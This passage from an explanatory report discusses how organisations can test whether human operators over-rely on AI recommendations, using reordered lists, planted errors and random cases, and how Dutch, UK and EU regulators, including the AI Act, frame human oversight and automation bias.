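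Benk and Miller found that participants who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones but had about the same criterion as those who knew less. They conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices. Their participants were members of the public, though, so whether trained operators would resist the shift is still unknown.

A reordering test can't detect that an operator has started to accept weaker evidence, since the operator may do so equally in every row. Planted errors can reveal this change if the organisers report the shares of right and wrong recommendations that operators accept as separate figures, and compare them with the shares of the same actions that other operators accept without seeing a recommendation.

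### What a rehearsal leaves out

A dry run has no real consequences, which may make operators less careful. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, had 114 people find the right exit from difficult mazes with help from a simulated AI. Each person earned $0.01 per correct maze in one half of the session and $0.50 in the other. Participants followed wrong advice less often in the $0.50 half. The formula from Holstein and colleagues predicts this, because the same effort matters less when the reward is larger.

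Operators take more care when they know someone is watching, but the low stakes of a dry run may make them less careful, so a dry run may understate or overstate over-reliance. Comparing the dry run with work logs provides a partial check. If operators usually open three simulations in the dry run but only one in similar cases on shift, the dry run makes them look more careful than they are.

Time pressure may affect the size of mistakes more than their number. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the pathologists did not follow wrong advice more often when they had to hurry, but following it made their estimates much worse than it did when they had time. A dry run without time pressure could therefore give a fair count of wrong choices and still underestimate how large the mistakes would be.

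Long tests may create the over-reliance they measure. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues asked 47 people to read 50 short biographies and choose each person's occupation with the help of an AI prediction. The biographies came in ten blocks of five, each with one wrong prediction. Some participants did all ten blocks in one session, while others waited at least an hour between blocks. Some people in each group also saw highlighted words that explained the predictions.

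In the single session, the fitted rate of following wrong predictions rose from about 47% in the first block to 60% in the last, while the time per biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10. If tiredness caused the rise, short sessions should have reduced it, but they didn't clearly do so. With short sessions, over-reliance still rose among people who saw explanations and fell slightly among those who didn't, but there were too few participants to conclude much from the difference. Many participants also found ten separate sessions annoying, so the shorter format may not have been less tiring.

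Zhang, Tong and colleagues do not settle the cause. People may have grown tired, or they may have come to trust a system that was right 80% of the time. Such trust would also develop in live work, so it would be a mistake to design the test to avoid it.

If each operator sees the cases in a different random sequence, the organisers can compare the first and last few lists to check whether operators take the first row more often towards the end. If they do, the organisers should recruit more operators and give each one fewer lists, which also makes the estimate more precise. The number of lists should still be close to the operator's normal workload. Five lists are plenty for a controller who handles one overload a day, but someone who clears 50 alerts in a shift may behave very differently on the fiftieth.

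## Can the tests be run in live work, and what do regulators expect?

Testing operators in live work avoids the artificial conditions of a rehearsal, but their choices have real effects. Swapping two almost equally good options carries little risk. Planting a wrong recommendation could do serious harm, so the test needs a safeguard that stops the operator's decision before it takes effect.

### Swapping options that are almost equally good

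An organisation that wants to randomise the order in live work first has to set a tolerance, the largest difference in predicted results it will accept between options that change places. Suppose two options may swap only if their predicted loads on the overloaded line differ by less than five percentage points and they need the same redispatch. The actions at substations A and B leave the line at 86% and 90% without redispatch, so the software may swap them. The action at C leaves it at 95%, five points more than B and nine more than A, so it stays in the third row. The two options that need redispatch also stay where they are.

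The tolerance has to hold for every pair of actions in the group, not just for neighbours. If three actions were spaced four points apart, a full shuffle could put the worst one first, eight points below the best.

Two actions can also be equally bad, so both should leave every line safely below its limit. Predictions can be wrong too, and a gap of four points may become much larger if the wind changes, so the software should compare the actions under several forecasts and swap them only if the gap stays within the tolerance in every forecast. If the operator has just a few minutes to act, the list should keep its normal order.

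Under these rules, swapping should add little load on average. In the earlier swap example, 80% of operators chose A when it came first and 45% when it came second. If the software swaps one eligible list in five and everyone who abandons A chooses B, the line will carry an average of 0.2 × 0.35 × 4 = 0.28 percentage points more load.

The test is slow, though. Suppose a control room makes 1,000 decisions a year, and in 100 of them the two leading options are within the tolerance. Swapping the options in one in five of those gives only 20 swapped lists a year. The 35-point difference between 80% and 45% would then have a margin of error of about 23.5 points, before allowing for individual habits. Swapping half of the 100 would reduce the margin to about 18 points.

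A live swap also measures the first row's influence on operators only where that influence does little harm. Operators who take the first of two near-equal options may see no reason to prefer the other. Testing whether they would also take a clearly inferior option still requires a rehearsal.

### Why the log needs the probability of each order

An organisation may want to swap some lists more often than others. In an invented example, the software swaps the top two options in half the lists where the gap between them is under two points, but in only a tenth of those with a gap of two to five points. The operators weigh the options carefully, and position does not affect their choices.

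| Gap between the top two | Top-ranked option shown first | Times chosen | Top-ranked option shown second | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 points | 250 lists | 125 (50%) | 250 lists | 125 (50%) |
| 2 to 5 points | 450 lists | 360 (80%) | 50 lists | 40 (80%) |
| Total | 700 lists | 485 (69%) | 300 lists | 165 (55%) |

In each kind of case, the operators choose the top-ranked option equally often in either position. But there appears to be a position effect of 14 points in the totals, because the software mostly shows the top-ranked option first when that option has a clearer lead.

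To correct this, the analyst divides each count by the probability of the order the operators saw. For lists with the top-ranked option first, this gives 125/0.5 + 360/0.9 = 650. For lists with it second, it gives 125/0.5 + 40/0.1 = 650. Both are out of 1,000 lists, so the corrected share is 65% in either position and the false effect disappears. The software should record the probability when it displays the list, because it may be impossible to work out later if the rule has changed. Lists that the software never swaps can't contribute to the comparison.

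### When the options are people

The order of a list of job applicants or benefit claimants can affect who gets a job or faces an investigation. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), gives the example of a list sorted alphabetically by place, where someone from Amsterdam may be more likely to face further investigation than someone from Zoetermeer.

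There is a good argument for randomising lists of people even when nobody is running a test, because a fixed order puts the same people at a disadvantage every time. Randomising spreads the disadvantage by chance, but it doesn't make individual decisions fair, since an applicant can still lose a job to an equally good one who happened to come first. In the draft, the authority warns that presenting a decision differently could change the decision itself, and that organisations must treat people equally. If a test shows a strong position effect, the organisation should try to reduce it, for example by having staff assess each person separately before comparing them.

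### Stopping a planted error in time

When a live test reorders nearly equal options, the worst likely result is a slightly hotter power line. But an operator who confirms a planted error could cause a blackout or send a patient home with the wrong treatment, so in those tests the software has to intercept the decision, tell the operator about the test and show the genuine list.

A second person's approval is not enough protection against planted errors. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends that a second person check critical decisions (the "four-eyes principle"). This is a sensible precaution in ordinary work, but the second person may trust the assistant as much as the first does, and a planted error that both miss would take effect.

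Inventing the whole case is safer. The EDPS describes an X-ray screening system that adds realistic images of fictional threats at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells the screener whether they found or missed the threat. The threat exists only on the screen, so missing it lets nothing dangerous through. Similarly, a grid operator could be shown a fictional overload with a wrong recommendation at the top, and a caseworker could be given a file about a fictional claimant. The test would then not delay a decision about a real power line or person.

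A fictional overload still distracts the operator from the real grid, so the organisation can run one only in quiet periods. This removes much of the advantage of testing in live work, because operators are probably most likely to accept bad advice when they are busy. A simulator is better for testing operators under severe time pressure.

### Recorded corrections in Polish job centres

Monitoring can discourage the overrides it is supposed to measure. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, which determined how much support they received. Advisers could change the algorithm's decision.

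According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the advisers received a handbook that said the system recorded every change, including corrections to data. They rarely went against the algorithm because they feared punishment for errors. One adviser recalled that a trainer who had helped design the tool warned staff not to correct profiles, because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

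The advisers also had too much work, too little training and no clear rules on when to override, so it is hard to say how many more corrections they would have made if nobody had recorded them. But the trainer's warning is strong evidence that the records mattered. In the model described earlier, operators face personal consequences for a mistake made against a recommendation, and the handbook made those consequences worse.

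A dry run might have shown how often the advisers really agreed with the algorithm, but only if they had believed the ministry would not see the results.

The Dutch authority warns more generally that monitoring can have a "chilling effect", making people less willing to question an algorithm openly. It says organisations can help prevent this through how they monitor staff and explain the monitoring. The Polish case suggests, more specifically, that organisations should record acceptances and overrides in the same way and tell staff that they do. Asking for reasons after a random selection of all decisions, as suggested earlier, also avoids making overrides look suspicious.

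An organisation can check whether detailed logging discourages overrides by introducing it in some teams a few months before others. During that time, the software only needs to count each team's overrides anonymously. If the override rate falls from 8% to 3% in the teams with detailed logging and stays at 8% elsewhere, the logging has probably discouraged people from overriding.

### Consent, disclosure and discipline

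Consent is harder to obtain for live tests than for a rehearsal. Asking before each test would alert operators to it, and employees may not feel free to refuse their employer. The organisation can instead describe the whole programme in advance, discuss it with staff representatives and let operators opt out without giving a reason. The software would then keep the normal order for anyone who opted out. The results should state how many operators opted out, because they may be the ones who rely most on the first row.

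How much to tell operators depends on the test. They can know that near-equal options appear in random order without invalidating a live swap. Operators are then not misled by the screen, and the list works like the openly unranked lists described earlier. With planted errors, the organisation can tell operators that tests will happen but not when. Some will probably become more careful. If the extra care lasts, the organisation benefits, even though the test becomes a poorer measure of how they worked before.

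In the draft, the Dutch authority does not fully settle whether managers may use test results against staff. It says that people should not be punished for a mistake they make when going against an algorithm, but adds that incorrect decisions can still have consequences for them. A workable rule is to give individual test results only to the operator concerned and give managers only group figures. Serious misconduct in real decisions would still go through the usual procedures. In a team of eight, managers may be able to work out who did badly even from group figures, so the organisation may have to combine results from several teams or sites.

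There is also a practical reason not to blame individuals. If most of a team confirms the first row without reading further, the workload or the screen is a more likely cause than individual carelessness. Similarly, when a controller misses a critical alert and an accident follows, the EDPS recommends asking why there were so many alerts to manage, instead of why the controller failed to stop the accident.

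### Official duties and suggestions

None of the texts in the following table requires a test with reordered recommendations. They include the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO).

| Text | Status | Closest match to the tests described here |
|---|---|---|
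| Dutch consultation draft | Suggestions | Varied order, randomly added cases, rejection rates, "mystery shopping" |
| ICO audit toolkit | Expectations and options | Expected: a log of overrides with reasons. Optional: "mystery shopping" |
| EDPS paper | No legal interpretation | Audits of how far operators depend on a system |
| EU AI Act | Law | Automatic logs and measures to keep people aware of automation bias, for high-risk systems |

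The Dutch suggestions concern Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The article generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation can avoid this prohibition by giving a person a meaningful role in the decision, but a token check doesn't count.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, published its final guidance in July 2025. Its press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), describes the guidance as practical help, and Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) says it consists of examples and questions. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* reports that some organisations responding to the consultation were worried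 about the guidance's legal status and wanted it clarified. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) says the guidance "mandates" clear interfaces, but the authority's own description is the better guide to its status. Digital Policy Alert's summary also lists override rates among the measures for monitoring.

The March 2025 consultation draft comes closest to recommending that systems vary the order of their output. To keep staff alert and stop the work from becoming routine, the authority suggests varying how the system presents its output, and it asks organisations whether the output appears in a different order. It also suggests regularly giving staff decisions to make without the algorithm. To use the varied order as a test, an organisation would also have to record each order and compare the choices staff made.

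Another suggestion is to add randomly chosen people to those the algorithm has selected for review, so that staff can't assume everyone on the list belongs there. Suppose a benefits office mixes 20 random files with 80 that an algorithm flagged for possible fraud, without telling caseworkers which are which. Fraud is rare among claimants in general, so if caseworkers want to investigate 60% of the flagged claimants and 50% of the random ones, they are probably treating a file's presence on the list as evidence. This test can expose over-reliance that reordering the files would miss.

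Adding random cases can expose real claimants to further investigation, which the authority itself notes can affect people significantly. Someone who knows which files are random should check them before the office contacts anyone. Random cases can also help check the algorithm. *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), the regulator's appendices to a letter to the Dutch tax authority, recommends comparing an algorithm's selections with a random sample to see whether it selects some groups too often.

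For monitoring, the draft suggests tracking how often staff reject the algorithm's output, but only as a starting point for further investigation. This caution is right because a rejection rate has the same weakness as an acceptance rate. The draft also suggests recurring "mystery shopping", which is much the same as a reliance drill. The organisation deliberately introduces misleading data or outputs and checks whether staff notice.

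The duty behind these suggestions is stricter than the suggestions. The tax authority had more than 100 tools for selecting tax returns and similar cases for attention, and reported human involvement for over three quarters of them. In the appendices, the regulator told it to establish whether that involvement was meaningful. Employees must be able to overrule the algorithm and must do so when necessary. If time pressure or an unclear system makes this difficult, the decision may still count as solely automated. The draft also cites an Austrian court ruling that an organisation must train and instruct staff not to accept an algorithm's results uncritically. An organisation therefore needs some evidence that its staff can and do reject bad advice, but it can choose how to gather that evidence.

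### The British toolkit and the EDPS paper

The ICO separates "ways to meet our expectations" from "options to consider". Its expectations include logging overrides and the reasons for them, giving reviewers a manageable caseload, and documenting the sampling method and sample size for tests. It lists mystery shopping with deliberately misleading information only as an option.

The log of overrides could repeat the Polish mistake if staff have to explain themselves only when they disagree with the system. But the ICO also expects organisations to log human review decisions more generally, including what reviewers considered. An organisation could ask for reasons after every override and after a random sample of acceptances. This would meet the expectation to log overrides and make overriding somewhat less burdensome relative to accepting.

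The EDPS says its paper offers no legal interpretation, so its recommendations are not duties. The paper calls for regular external audits of human oversight, including how uncritically operators depend on a system's output. It cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS accepts that this may reflect trust in the tool, but says it also raises doubts about how independent the officers' judgement is. An acceptance rate alone can't show whether officers are relying on the system too much.

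The EDPS also wants auditors to consider whether people should make their own judgement before they see the system's. It recommends training operators with examples of the system's failures, citing research in which direct exposure to failures reduced automation bias. An organisation could do this with its own cases in the debrief after a dry run.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's rules on human oversight apply to systems it classifies as high-risk, including many used in recruitment, education and public services. The Act also classifies some safety components of electricity supply as high-risk, though it may be debatable whether an assistant that only advises a grid controller counts as one. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

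- Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically.
- Article 14 requires providers to design systems that people can oversee effectively. Under Article 14(4)(b), the people responsible for oversight must be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the output, which the Act calls automation bias.
- Article 26 requires deployers to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months.

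When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, it set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. An organisation should check which date now applies to its system.

Logs that meet these rules may not contain enough data for a posteriori validation. Article 12 doesn't specifically require a record of the options an operator saw or their order on the screen. And in six months, an operator who handles one list each working day makes only about 130 decisions. If the system is wrong 2% of the time, two or three of them will involve a wrong recommendation.

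It is uncertain what the duty on automation bias requires in practice. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, warn that providers may treat it as a duty to put a notice in the instructions. They argue that a notice is not enough because Article 14 requires effective oversight, so providers must assess whether their measures work. They also argue that deployers share the duty to the extent that they control the causes of automation bias, such as workload and training. Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias, so their argument about deployers is an interpretation, though a plausible one.

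The duty would be difficult to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that awareness is a state of mind, and that people can rarely tell from a single decision that automation bias influenced it. They expect re-enacting the oversight process as an experiment to be too expensive in most legal cases. For now, they think it is more practical for experts to review the records, for example by checking timestamps for decisions made too quickly.

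They see a further obstacle: proving over-reliance requires a known right answer, and people may disagree about what that is. In one of their examples, a recruitment system selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's 80% fairness standard, but the employer may still consider the selection fair. An expert who wanted to prove over-reliance would first have to decide whether the provider or the employer was right.

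A reordering test partly avoids this problem. If staff choose whichever candidate appears first, the test shows a position effect without anyone having to agree on the best candidate. This would be evidence of their habits during the test, but it would not prove what happened in an earlier decision.

Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing a particular oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard" for dealing with automation bias, but they doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies will want to impose such a costly measure on every high-risk system. They propose instead that the Act's technical standards refer to the current state of research, possibly with a checklist of causes and remedies. Their doubt is reasonable, since a small employer may have neither a simulator nor enough staff for a useful test. It is less persuasive for a grid operator or hospital that already runs simulated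 exercises, because reordering some lists in those exercises would add little cost.

They also point out that the Act mentions only over-reliance, so providers may encourage people to reject too much advice. A standard based on planted errors would also need to count how often people reject good recommendations.

Complying with the AI Act would not necessarily satisfy the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier cite a 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. On their reading, a decision counts as automated if it rests decisively on an automated result, even when a person could decide otherwise. If a dry run shows that caseworkers confirm whatever is at the top of the list, a claimant's lawyer could use the result to argue that the real decisions were automated. This gives organisations a reason not to run the test. Regulators could offset it by giving credit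 to organisations that test their staff and correct the problems they find.
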